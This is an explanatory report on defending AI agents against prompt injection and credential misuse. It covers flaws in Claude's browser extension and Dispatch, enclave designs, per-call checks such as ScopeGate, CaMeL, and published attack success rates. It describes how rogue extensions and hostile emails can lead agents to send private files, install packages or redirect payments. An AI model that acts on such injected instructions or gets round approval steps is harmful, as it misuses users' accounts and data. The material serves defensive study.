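In spring 2026 the security firm LayerX found that other extensions in the same browser could give instructions to Claude's extension, and it called Claude "a confused deputy". Claude's extension accepted messages from the claude.ai website without checking which script on the site had sent them. An extension with no special permissions could therefore place a script on the site and have Claude send mail or share private files.

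Anthropic added approval steps and later limited these outside requests to nine fixed tasks. In July the security firm Manifold Security reported that the sender could still be an impostor, because Claude's extension started one of the nine tasks when a particular button on claude.ai was clicked, without checking whether a person or a script had clicked it. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, a recent Google document or the calendar. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026), the restriction limited what another extension could ask for without controlling who could ask.

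By default, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything, and Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10. If the user had chosen to let Claude act without asking, the task ran at once, and Manifold rated the flaw 9.6. The attacker first needed a malicious extension with access to claude.ai in the user's browser, and could only pick from the fixed tasks, a much narrower power than the one LayerX had found.

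Manifold had reported the problem to Anthropic on 21 May. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day and then closed it, saying that an earlier report already covered the problem and was still awaiting a complete fix. Manifold also reported that the extension could start in a mode without approvals if its own web address specified that mode. Anthropic closed that report too, because only the extension could set the address, and only for tasks the user had already told it to run unattended. The Hacker News inspected the version released on 7 July, eight releases after the one Manifold had tested, and found both pieces of code unchanged. No patch was available on 14 July.

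The July attack worked because conventional code treated a script's click as the user's. The model made no error, and Manifold could reproduce it with any of the Claude models the extension offered. Checking the request's origin would not have stopped the attack either, because the script was running on claude.ai. Peter W described the same limit of origin checks in 2001, using the example of hostile content inside a trusted webmail site.

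### Commands from a browser to another computer

A related flaw let an attacker go from the browser to the rest of the machine. Claude Dispatch was a feature for sending work from a phone or browser to Claude's desktop program, which can run commands. In *ThisBash Escape* (Forever Security, November 2026), Weizman found that an extension able to control claude.ai could also send commands to the desktop program and click the approval buttons that appeared on the website. In the demonstration, Claude at first held off on installing an unfamiliar package, but installed it after the extension sent a reassuring message in the user's name. The package only opened the calculator.

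Browsers are supposed to stop extensions from running programs on the computer, but this extension stayed within its browser permissions and had the desktop agent run the program. The extension and the agent did not have to be on the same computer. If Ana used one Claude account at home and at work, a malicious extension in the browser on her home computer could have directed the agent on her work laptop.

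Weizman reported the flaw on 14 May. Anthropic accepted the report as valid and planned to retire Dispatch around the end of October. Weizman argues that other features, including remote control of Claude Code, also treat a logged-in web session as enough evidence that the user wants a command to run. Forever sells security products for companies, but the argument is sound, because a website session was designed to control an account on that website and the user may not expect it to control a computer.

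### What local execution changes for Ana

Suppose Ana replaces her hosted assistant with one on her laptop. Her Gmail token is in the keychain, and the code the model writes runs in a virtual machine that can access only her invoice folder. Then the stranger emails to ask for her invoices.

If the model treats the email as an instruction, the invoices go out just as they did from the hosted assistant. The virtual machine does not block the outgoing message, because the harness runs outside it and uses the mail connection Ana set up. An approval prompt or a classifier might stop the message, as either might have on the vendor's servers. Local execution therefore does not prevent an agent from using Ana's authority on a stranger's behalf.

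Local execution does most to prevent the vendor's staff or machines from abusing Ana's credential. Her Gmail token is not in the vendor's vault, so an employee cannot take it from there. But the vendor still receives the mail that the model reads, and it writes and updates the program that uses the token. Ana also has to check how her accounts are connected. If her local assistant reaches Gmail through a remote MCP server, that server may keep a Gmail credential on somebody else's computer.

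Local execution makes it harder to steal many users' tokens at once. The Drift thieves reached hundreds of companies through one vendor's token store, whereas stealing tokens from hundreds of laptops would require breaking into each one. An individual laptop may be easier to break into than a well-run vault, though, and it often holds credentials for many services. Cowork's design keeps the main credential away from code the model writes, but in Anthropic's exercise the employee's cloud credentials were in an ordinary file.

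An agent that runs locally can still use its own wider authority for someone who lacks it. If the staff assistant ran on Ana's laptop but logged in as an administrator, it could still show her everyone's salaries. Browser agents also add a new form of this failure, in which the party without permission is another program. LayerX's extension had no permission to read Gmail, but Claude's extension did, and Claude used that permission on behalf of LayerX's extension.

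Running the agent locally also exposes Ana's laptop. An attacker who misled her hosted mail assistant could misuse her mailbox, but a misled local agent may be able to read her files, run commands and use every site where she is logged in. How much it can reach depends on its design. Cowork limits the agent's code to a folder she chose, while a browser agent starts with all her logged-in sessions. If Ana only wants summaries of her mail, a hosted assistant with a read-only token may put less at risk than a local agent in her everyday browser, even though the vendor holds the token.

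## Enclaves: hiding credentials from the company that runs the agent

An assistant that works while Ana's laptop is shut has to run on a server that has access to her token. An enclave is a hardware-protected area of a computer, designed so that even the computer's operator can't read its contents. If her token were kept in an enclave, a vendor could run the assistant without its staff being able to look up the token.

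### Lending an account without the password

The idea is older than today's AI agents. Matetic, Schneider and colleagues built *DelegaTEE* (2018), a system for lending other people access to online accounts. In one example, a conference organiser wants an assistant to answer attendees' questions from the organiser's mailbox. Email offered no way to share part of an account, so the organiser would have had to hand over the password.

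DelegaTEE puts the owner's password and rules in an enclave. The assistant sends each request to the enclave, which logs in to the mail server and applies the rules to whatever goes in or out. The organiser could let the assistant read only messages that mention the conference, reply to them but not start new ones, and delete nothing. Before sending the password, the owner's software checks which program is running in the enclave.

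The enclave could run on the borrower's computer or on a broker's server. Fetching an inbox took 1.12 seconds on average without an enclave, 1.19 with one and 1.45 through the broker. Other versions handled card payments, PayPal and ordinary websites. For websites, the enclave encrypted the login cookies before passing them to the borrower, so that the borrower couldn't use them to get around the rules.

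Writing the rules was harder than enforcing them. Each service needed its own program, and the owner still had to choose sensible settings. Matetic and colleagues expected experts to review ready-made rules in a curated "app store".

The mail service did not have to agree to this or even know about it. The design was partly meant to make it hard for a service to tell the borrower from the owner, and Matetic and colleagues acknowledge that people could use it to break a service's terms. Amazon's complaint about Comet would apply here too.

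### How attestation releases a token

DelegaTEE used Intel's SGX, which protects part of a program. Newer Intel and AMD chips can protect a whole virtual machine, so an agent's software can run inside with few changes. AMD's version encrypts the virtual machine's memory, and the software that manages the physical computer cannot decrypt it (SiliconANGLE, 2025). An employee who copied the memory would get only encrypted data.

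Encryption alone would not protect Ana, because the vendor chooses the program that runs in the enclave, and that program could send her token anywhere. Remote attestation lets her phone check the program before sending the token. The steps below follow the design of Omega, an agent platform that Bodea, Misono and colleagues describe in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025).

1. Ana's phone sends the enclave a random number.
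2. The enclave creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one in protected memory.
3. The chip signs a statement containing the random number, a hash of the public key and a measurement of the enclave's software. The measurement is also a hash, so any change to the software changes it.
4. The phone checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer and that the measurement matches a version it trusts. It also looks for its own random number, because the vendor might be replaying an old statement.
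5. The phone and the enclave use their keys to agree on a shared encryption key, which the vendor cannot work out.
6. The phone releases the credential, encrypted with the shared key.

OAuth complicates the last step because Ana's phone never holds the token. The enclave would have to create the code verifier and exchange the authorization code itself, over a connection that ends inside the enclave. The phone would withhold the code instead of the token until the check succeeded.

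The token also has to survive a restart. An SGX enclave can encrypt data with a key that is private to that enclave on that machine, and store the result on an ordinary disk. The operator cannot read the encrypted copy but could replace it with an older one. If Ana had tightened her assistant's rules last week, the older copy might bring back the looser ones. Omega detects the replacement by adding a counter value to each stored entry. When DelegaTEE ran on the borrower's computer, it avoided the problem by storing nothing, so the owner had to send the password again after every restart.

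### Omega: protecting the whole agent

If the enclave held only the token, the vendor could still read Ana's mail when the assistant passed it to the model. Omega therefore protects the agents, the model and the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model. It assumes an attacker who controls the rest of the cloud computer, including its operating system, network and disks.

Giving each agent its own protected virtual machine would be slow and wasteful. One takes about 18 seconds to start, and AMD's hardware supports only about 500 per computer. Omega instead puts many agents in one virtual machine with three levels of privilege:

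- A small monitor at the top level measures the other software as it starts.
- The middle level manages storage and the GPU, and enforces the rules on what agents may do.
- The agents and the model run at the bottom level, where they cannot read the memory of the levels above or of one another.

An agent has no network connection of its own. To use a tool, it sends a request to the middle level, which checks the request against a policy before forwarding it. The middle level also checks the GPU's own attestation and encrypts everything that passes between the GPU and the main processor.

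An agent's behaviour depends on parts that may come from several companies, such as the model and the agent's code. Omega measures each part. When a task is finished, Omega returns a signed statement that links the result to the request, the policy, the model and the code. Measuring from scratch takes 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent, so Omega reuses earlier measurements of unchanged parts. Bodea and colleagues used a program that analyses security protocols to prove that a user who accepts the statement has a result from a genuine Omega system, provided the hardware's attestation works.

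Omega's design also calls for authenticating and measuring outside tools and other agents before relying on them. Omega then assumes they behave as measured and does not defend against someone taking them over later. Gmail would stay outside the enclave, on Google's machines.

The researchers tested Omega's speed by having agents that ran on a small model carry out tasks on imitation websites. Omega took 5–20% less time per step than a system with a separate protected virtual machine for each agent. On average, it was 7% slower than ordinary virtual machines and 36% slower than containers, neither of which protects data from the operator.

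The prototype left out the three privilege levels and the measured start-up, so the tests do not show that the levels would confine a hostile agent. Bodea and colleagues estimate that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time.

They also tested five kinds of injected instruction. Without a policy, about 98% of the attacks succeeded against the open model GPT OSS 120B, and with a policy, none did. For one of the five kinds, the defence was to ask the user for confirmation. The researchers had written a policy for each scenario, so the result shows that Omega enforces its rules but doesn't show whether users would think of the right rules in advance. Even when an attack was blocked, the model did not always make the correct tool call. It did so 99% of the time without an attack, 71% under attack without a policy, and 81% under attack with one.

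Software can check tool calls without an enclave, but an enclave prevents the operator from secretly turning the checks off and gives the user evidence that they are running.

### What was mature by 2026

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveys the use of protected hardware for AI agents. The evidence was strongest for inference, the step in which a model processes text and produces an answer. In one set of measurements, protecting NVIDIA's GPUs reduced the amount of text a model could process by only 4–8%.

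The other parts of an agent had much less protection. According to Forough and colleagues, none of the systems in use protected the long-term stores where agents keep documents and past conversations. They rate Omega among the more complete designs but say it only partially protects memory.

Attestation also becomes harder when several agents share a task. Suppose Ana's assistant passes work to a second agent, which calls a tool on a third company's server. Her phone can check the assistant's enclave, but there is no established way to combine the checks along the chain. MCP had no built-in way for a tool server to prove that it runs in an enclave, though researchers have proposed an extension that adds attestation. Even a complete set of checks would show only which software ran at each step, so the last action might still go beyond what Ana asked for.

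### Which consumer services use attested hardware

Google and Apple both use attested hardware for some of their consumer AI features. Google's *Private AI Compute* describes a cloud service whose users' data is available to nobody else, "not even Google". According to TechInformed, its first uses included Magic Cue suggestions on Pixel 10 phones and summaries in the Recorder app. InfoQ (2025) reports that the service protects work on both ordinary processors and Google's own AI chips.

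Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 on servers with its own chips. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the service would also run in Google's data centres, on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs, for demanding work that includes "agentic tool-use". The expansion started as a preview that summer, and Apple kept its own servers running, according to InfoQ (2026).

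Apple's Private Cloud Compute is stateless. It does not retain a user's data after answering a request, so it could not store a refresh token for an assistant that works overnight. NVIDIA describes its part in the service as inference. The mention of tool use does not mean that Apple keeps users' tokens in an enclave. A stateless service can still help an agent use tools if it only chooses the next step and the phone calls the tool with credentials stored on the device.

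Google has gone further towards storage. In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a lasting memory that protects a user's data across devices. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as a plan. A protected token store would need much the same technology, since it also has to keep private data between requests. But the protection Apple and Google have announced appears to cover inference and, at Google, memory, but not stored OAuth tokens or the calls an assistant makes with them.

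### The enclave sends the invoices

Suppose Ana's vendor goes further and puts the harness, model, proxy and vault in an enclave. Her phone checks the enclave's measurement and completes the connection to Gmail. An engineer who inspects the server's memory cannot read her token or her mail. A thief who copies the vendor's disks, as the Drift thieves might have done, gets only encrypted tokens.

If the model treats the stranger's email as an instruction, the agent still sends the invoices. The enclave's measurement is still correct, because nobody changed the software. Forough and colleagues write that if an agent's behaviour is flawed, an enclave "will faithfully execute" it, and that such hardware can't prevent prompt injection.

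DelegaTEE's reply-only rule would help only a little, because the stranger could ask for the invoices in a reply.

The enclave may also make the theft harder to investigate, because the vendor cannot read the assistant's calls and so cannot search other customers' sessions for the same hostile email. Any filter for such emails has to run inside the enclave, and someone has to give Ana the records. Omega provides them by returning a tamper-evident log with each result. The vendor could still observe some activity from outside, such as when the assistant contacted Gmail and how much data it sent. Forough and colleagues treat such information as a privacy leak, but here it might provide the first clue to the theft.

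### Side channels and physical access

Researchers have broken enclaves, in many cases through side channels, which reveal secrets indirectly through effects such as timing or patterns of memory use. Forough and colleagues describe attacks on SGX that used the operating system to track which parts of memory an enclave requested, revealing information about its data. Another attack, Foreshadow, recovered an enclave's keys by exploiting the way processors run instructions ahead of time.

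Stolen keys can undermine attestation as well as secrecy. Matetic and colleagues point out that someone with SGX's internal keys could forge attestations. Ana's phone might then send her credential to an ordinary program that the vendor's staff can read.

The vendor is also better placed than most attackers to carry out physical and side-channel attacks, because it owns the machine or rents it from a company that does. Omega does not defend against either kind of attack, and DelegaTEE excludes side channels from its threat model.

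In response, DelegaTEE adds a second barrier. An outsider with forged attestations would still have to get past its separate login checks and take over the software on the machine that runs the enclave. This does not help against a dishonest broker, which already controls that software.

Apple's reply is more relevant to an untrusted operator. Apple says it does not rely on the enclave alone and applies its security requirements to all the software on the machine. It keeps a tamper-evident record of every Google machine in the service. For components that could leak user data, attestation must use hardware from at least two independent suppliers, so keys stolen from one supplier should not be enough to forge an attestation. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during the summer preview.

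Attestation also helps after researchers find a flaw, because the signed statement can include the version of the chip's built-in software. A phone can then refuse to connect to a machine that lacks the fix, but this doesn't protect against flaws that nobody has reported.

To save time, some systems put only part of a model in the enclave and disguise the rest. Forough and colleagues cite a 2026 attack that used a repeated secret in such systems to recover the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model in about six minutes. Protecting the whole model avoids this weakness.

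Even an imperfect enclave makes it harder for a dishonest employee to read a token. The employee would have to attack the hardware or exploit a flaw in the software inside, whereas reading a token from an ordinary vault may take only a database query.

### Who checks the measured code

Ana's phone can use a matching measurement to verify that the enclave is running a particular version of the software, but somebody still has to decide whether that version is safe. Forough and colleagues note that software still passes attestation if someone added a backdoor before it was measured.

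Ana cannot make that judgement herself, and it is difficult even for experts. DelegaTEE's mail program had about 1,900 lines of its own code and a 51,000-line encryption library. Omega's trusted software includes the Linux operating system and the program that manages the agents. Each update also produces a new measurement, so reviewers have to check the software again.

Companies have responded by letting outsiders inspect more of their systems. An external auditor examined the initial design of Google's service, according to TechInformed. Google Cloud says it developed open-source software with Apple for the machines that run Apple's service. In *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*, Kerner (2026) reports that Cohere, which sells protected inference to businesses, plans to publish the software that runs its models so that auditors can check whether it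 logs or leaks data.

Apple promises to publish the executable code of every program the service runs and to give researchers access to live servers in a research mode. Outsiders can then look for backdoors, so Apple would risk exposure if it added one. But Apple devices accept only software that Apple has approved, so users still depend on Apple's judgement of each new version until outsiders have had time to study it.

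## Checking every call: ScopeGate and CaMeL

A vault, an enclave or a laptop's keychain can keep Ana's token from strangers, but none of them determines whether a particular email should be sent. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack authority for the request it is making, so they want a decision each time an agent uses a tool. When Ana connects her mailbox, nobody knows yet which messages the assistant will try to send.

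Per-call authorization is a check of this kind, in which software outside the model examines each requested action and its exact arguments, such as the recipient and the attachment. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) contrasts it with choosing which tools to offer an agent. A shop may give its support agent a tool for issuing refunds, but whether the agent may refund $400 to this account today is a separate decision. Checking the format of the arguments does not help, because an attacker's account number has the same format as a customer's. The paper calls the choice of tools "capability gating", although a refund tool that works for any account is closer to Tymshare's home files license than to one of Hardy's capabilities.

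### What three toolkits check by default

In June 2026 Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment services. Mellafe Zuvic looked for conventional code that compares the model's arguments with a policy before a call takes effect and refuses the call if anything goes wrong. All three let developers choose which tools to offer the model, but none included such a check by default.

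- LangChain and LangGraph find the tool by name, usually check the format of the arguments, and run it. Developers can attach code that observes each call, but that code cannot reliably veto one. They can also add a human approval step.
- LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and passes it the model's arguments. If the tool doesn't exist, LlamaIndex tells the model so and does not treat the request as a security event.
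- Stripe's toolkit lets developers limit the permitted actions and use a key with restricted permissions. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, customer or redirect address the model supplies.

Mellafe Zuvic then ran LangChain with a simulated shop, using a fixed output in place of a misled model. The output contained a request to change the account that receives the shop's payouts. LangChain made the change, and a similar test of LlamaIndex gave the same result.

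The audit describes these as design choices that leave the check to developers, not as vulnerabilities. *Delegation Without Trust* reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph's defaults. Stripe also runs a remote server that may have its own checks, but its code is not public.

### ScopeGate's five checks

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and its tools and contains no language model. The operator, such as Ana's vendor, writes a policy in advance. ScopeGate compares each call with it in this order:

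1. **Scope.** The policy must list the tool. ScopeGate refuses any other tool, including one with a slightly misspelled name.
2. **Authorization.** If the policy restricts an argument, its value must be on the list for that argument. The payout change fails here, because the list contains only the shop's own account.
3. **Money ceiling.** The amount of a payment or refund must be an ordinary number between zero and a set limit.
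4. **Idempotency.** Some actions require a key that identifies the request, so that repeating it doesn't, for example, pay someone twice. Trusted software must supply the key.
5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate allows only calls that have passed every check, and treats any error as a refusal.

The policy has to come from outside the model, because otherwise the text that misled the model into paying the wrong account could also mislead it into adding that account to the list. Mellafe Zuvic applies this rule even to policies that a model drafts before the agent starts work, and wants the policy to stay fixed throughout a conversation. ScopeGate doesn't consider why the model made a request, so it applies equally to a model that someone tampered with during training.

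ScopeGate blocked all 48 cases in a fixed test set, which included invisible characters, wrong data types and strange amounts. These cases had exposed a bug in an earlier version, which checked only whether an amount was greater than the limit. NaN, a special value that software can use to represent an invalid number, is never greater than any limit, so it passed the check.

A second test used the model GLM-5.2 as an attacker for 40 rounds. After each refusal, GLM-5.2 received the reason and tried again. It made 29 unauthorized requests, and ScopeGate refused them all. Of the other 11 attempts, nine were malformed and two were harmless requests that ScopeGate allowed. In a separate test, ScopeGate refused none of ten legitimate calls.

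Mellafe Zuvic, the paper's only author, built both the control and its tests, so the tests may miss the same problems the design missed. He acknowledges that the zeros apply only to these cases and this attacker, and calls for outside testing. The basic protection depends less on who tested it, because no wording in an email can add an account to a list that the model cannot change. An attacker would need a bug in ScopeGate, a mistake in the policy, or a tool that the agent can call without going through ScopeGate.

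### Ana's customer list

Suppose Ana's vendor puts ScopeGate in front of the proxy that holds her token, and lets the assistant send mail only to addresses in the firm's customer records. The stranger's email leads the model to issue a call that would forward the invoices to an outside address. ScopeGate blocks the call at the second check, before the proxy attaches the token.

If the email comes from a customer who wants to see what a competitor pays, ScopeGate allows the message because that customer's address is on the list. The published algorithm checks each argument against its own list, so it cannot express a rule that an invoice may go only to the customer named on it.

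The vendor could solve this by redesigning the tool. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), which proposes capabilities for AI agents, describes combining several permissions into one that the recipient cannot split. Ana's vendor could combine access to invoices with permission to send mail in a tool that takes an invoice number and sends that invoice to the address on record, so the model would never supply an address. At worst, the curious customer could get the tool to send the competitor its own invoice again.

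Semgrep also proposes that agents request permissions for each task, naming the operation, the files and an expiry time. The server then issues a capability limited to what the server offers, the agent requested and policy allows. The agent must include that capability in each call. In Semgrep's example, an agent gets permission to read a company's first-quarter reports for five minutes. One report contains an instruction to delete every file, but the agent's capability doesn't cover deletion, so the server refuses.

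The agent in this example asks for its permission before it reads the hostile report. Ana's assistant reads mail all day, so a stranger could influence what it requests, as with CapSeal's handles. The server would need a policy like ScopeGate's to decide what to grant. Semgrep also suggests a transition period in which a call without a capability falls back on the agent's ordinary permissions. During that period, a misled agent could avoid the limits by leaving the capability out.

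### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

ScopeGate lets a stranger's text influence the model and then checks the result. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, also limits what the text can influence. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted material. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works.

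Suppose Ana asks her assistant to answer everyone who has requested a copy of an invoice. The planning model sees her request but none of her mail, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A simplified version might look like this:

```python
messages = search_mail("copy of invoice")
for message in messages:
    request = extract(message, InvoiceRequest)
    invoice = find_invoice(request.number)
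    send_mail(request.address, invoice)
```

A conventional program called the interpreter then carries out the plan:

1. It searches the mailbox and labels each message with its source.
2. At the `extract` line, it gives a message to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools. That model returns only the invoice number and the reply address.
3. The interpreter stores these values with labels that record where they came from and who may read them.
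4. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

The stranger's email can mislead the quarantined model, but that model cannot add a step to the plan. If Ana had only asked who hasn't paid, the plan would contain no step for sending mail, and the email could not add one. The email could still make the answer wrong, for instance by leading the quarantined model to report that a customer has paid when they haven't.

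In the plan above, the stranger can supply an address and an invoice number, so the labels have to prevent the leak. The firm's software could label each invoice as readable only by the firm and the customer named on it. A policy for `send_mail` could then require that the recipient be allowed to read the attachment. This would block sending the invoice to the stranger or to the customer who wants a competitor's invoice. Someone still has to write the policy and label the invoices correctly.

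CaMeL's original design calls its labels capabilities, but they resemble the provenance labels of Rajani and colleagues. The interpreter labels the quarantined model's whole output according to the material that model read, which avoids much of the difficulty of tracing influence through a neural network.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents do office tasks with simulated tools while exposed to hostile text meant to redirect them. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks.

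CaMeL completed a much smaller share of tasks in a later test. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of the benchmark's 629 attack cases succeeded against CaMeL. But when there was no attack, CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks (30%), compared with 59 for SecureClaw, the rival system that the paper introduces. During attacks, CaMeL completed 195 of 629 tasks and SecureClaw 356. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's published code to their own set-up, and they had an interest in their own system doing better, so the 30% figure may understate what CaMeL can do.

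Results from other 2026 tests are more consistent on security than on overhead. *AutoDojo* (2026) measured attack success rates mostly below 3% for CaMeL and another defence, DRIFT, across several models. With no defence, 50.4% of standard attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than simple filters, because the planning model has to write a whole program.

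Some tasks fail because the planner cannot read the material they depend on. If Ana writes "do what the accountant's email asks", the steps are in the email, which the planner must not see. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, consider this a fundamental limitation of the approach.

### Extending CaMeL in 2026

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, by viewing and clicking. Such an agent normally views the screen before each step, which would expose the planner to hostile text. Their planner instead writes a plan in advance, with branches for what might appear, such as a cookie banner or a login page. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's AgentDojo plans. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the system kept up to 57% of the performance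 of leading models without this protection.

An attacker could still influence which branch the agent took. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie banner. The plan already included a step for closing such banners, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. CaMeL's policies are hard to apply to clicks, because a click at a given point on the screen might close a window or send a payment. This makes the approach less useful for an assistant in Ana's browser than for one with separate tools for mail and invoices.

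Several CaMeL agents working together can also be less secure than each one alone. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026) shows that hostile text read by one agent may affect the steps another takes. Suppose Ana's mail assistant sends a request to the agent that totals her invoices. If the second agent trusts the request, it may base its plan on text that came from a stranger.

The system of Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a map of the possible steps and uses a standard verification program to test every path. One of its rules is:

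$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{send\_money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient\_tainted} \lor \text{amount\_tainted}))$$

AG means "in every state on every path". Whenever the plan sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may come from an untrusted source. If a plan breaks a rule, the verification program returns an example of the violation, and the planning model can try to repair it. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about order, such as requiring an approval before a security team disconnects a computer. It sometimes rejects safe plans because it considers impossible paths through a loop.

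The money rule would stop a hostile email from redirecting a payment. But if Ana asked the assistant to pay a supplier's emailed invoice, the account number and amount would come from that email, so CaMeLoT would reject the plan. The firm could keep suppliers' account numbers in its own records, which would leave only the amount to confirm.

### How often models follow injected instructions

Developers also train models to resist injected instructions. A resistant model can handle situations that no policy covers, and it does not have to give up the tasks that CaMeL cannot complete. If models became reliable enough, per-call checks might not be worth the trouble.

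The best models already resist attacks well, but attackers who keep trying succeed more often than single-attempt results suggest. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on the first attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to earlier failures. In Gray Swan's 15-attempt test, attacks succeeded slightly more often against Mythos 5 (2.6%) and Fable 5 (2.8%) than against Opus 5, according to The Decoder. A stranger emailing Ana would find it harder to adapt than the testers did, because the assistant does not explain why an attack failed, but the stranger can also email thousands of other people.

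Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it includes. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), however, the model became better at resisting hostile web pages and tool results but worse at resisting hostile text that users paste in themselves.

This weakness also matters for CaMeL, because it trusts the user's request. If Ana pastes a stranger's email into her request, the planning model reads the email. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, an employee ran a hostile prompt in much the same way.

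Cheaper models have been much easier to mislead. Mellafe Zuvic tested 27 models with hostile text that presented an unauthorized action as a necessary part of the user's task. On average, the 15 flagship models attempted the action 18.9% of the time, compared with 60.3% for the 12 cheaper ones. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for GPT-4o mini.

The attack's wording also made a large difference. In a separate comparison, Mistral Large attempted the action 2.7% of the time when the hostile text contained a crude demand, and 45.9% of the time when the demand seemed to serve the task. A model that resists crude attacks in a test may therefore still be easy to mislead.

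These rates can't be compared with Anthropic's because the tests used different attacks and counted attempts in a sandbox, with no real money or data at risk. The test cases came from one author, and the two averages have no confidence intervals. Newer cheap models may do better. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports such an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October. A vendor that sorts millions of emails still has a financial reason to use a cheap model, and customers may not know which model processes their mail.

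For irreversible actions, even the lowest published attack success rates are too high to rely on training alone. Anthropic likewise writes that defences in the model "will never be 100% effective" and combines them with limits on what the agent can reach. Training is more useful for the many decisions that a policy doesn't cover, such as whether to believe a claim in an email.

### Tasks with no policy written in advance

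The main objection to per-call checks is that people use agents for tasks they have not fully thought through. Ana might ask her assistant to sort out a dispute with a supplier. That could mean writing to the supplier's new manager, sending old contracts to a lawyer or agreeing to a refund, and nobody could list the right recipients and amounts beforehand. A policy strict enough to block a stranger's request would also keep interrupting Ana's own task.

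ScopeGate's tests do not address this objection. They involved payments, where the correct account was known in advance, and included only ten legitimate calls, too few to show how often ScopeGate would interfere with varied office work. CaMeL needs fewer fixed lists because the plan comes from the request, but it has difficulty when the next step depends on what the assistant reads.

One possible answer is to derive the policy from the user's request. Nikolaou and colleagues use a language model to turn the request into formal requirements, then use conventional code to reject any that are malformed or refer to tools that don't exist. Mellafe Zuvic prohibits any part of a policy from coming from a model, which would rule this out. That prohibition is stricter than needed to prevent prompt injection alone, because a model that sees only Ana's own words cannot receive instructions from an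 email. But the model could still misunderstand her, and it would lose this protection if she pasted the email into her request.

The vendor could also reserve strict checks for actions that are hard to undo. Ana's assistant could read mail, compare contracts and draft letters without these checks, while payments and messages to new recipients would need a matching rule or her approval. Letting it read freely is safe only if it cannot send data out by another route, such as the web addresses used in the ShadowLeak attack.

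This would cover much of the supplier dispute. The assistant could collect the correspondence and prepare a message to the lawyer, and Ana would have to approve only the address and the attachments. She would see far fewer prompts than if she had to approve every step, which would reduce approval fatigue. But if she wanted the assistant to negotiate overnight with people she had never met, the vendor would have to let it write to strangers without her approval, and a rule about recipients could no longer protect her invoices.
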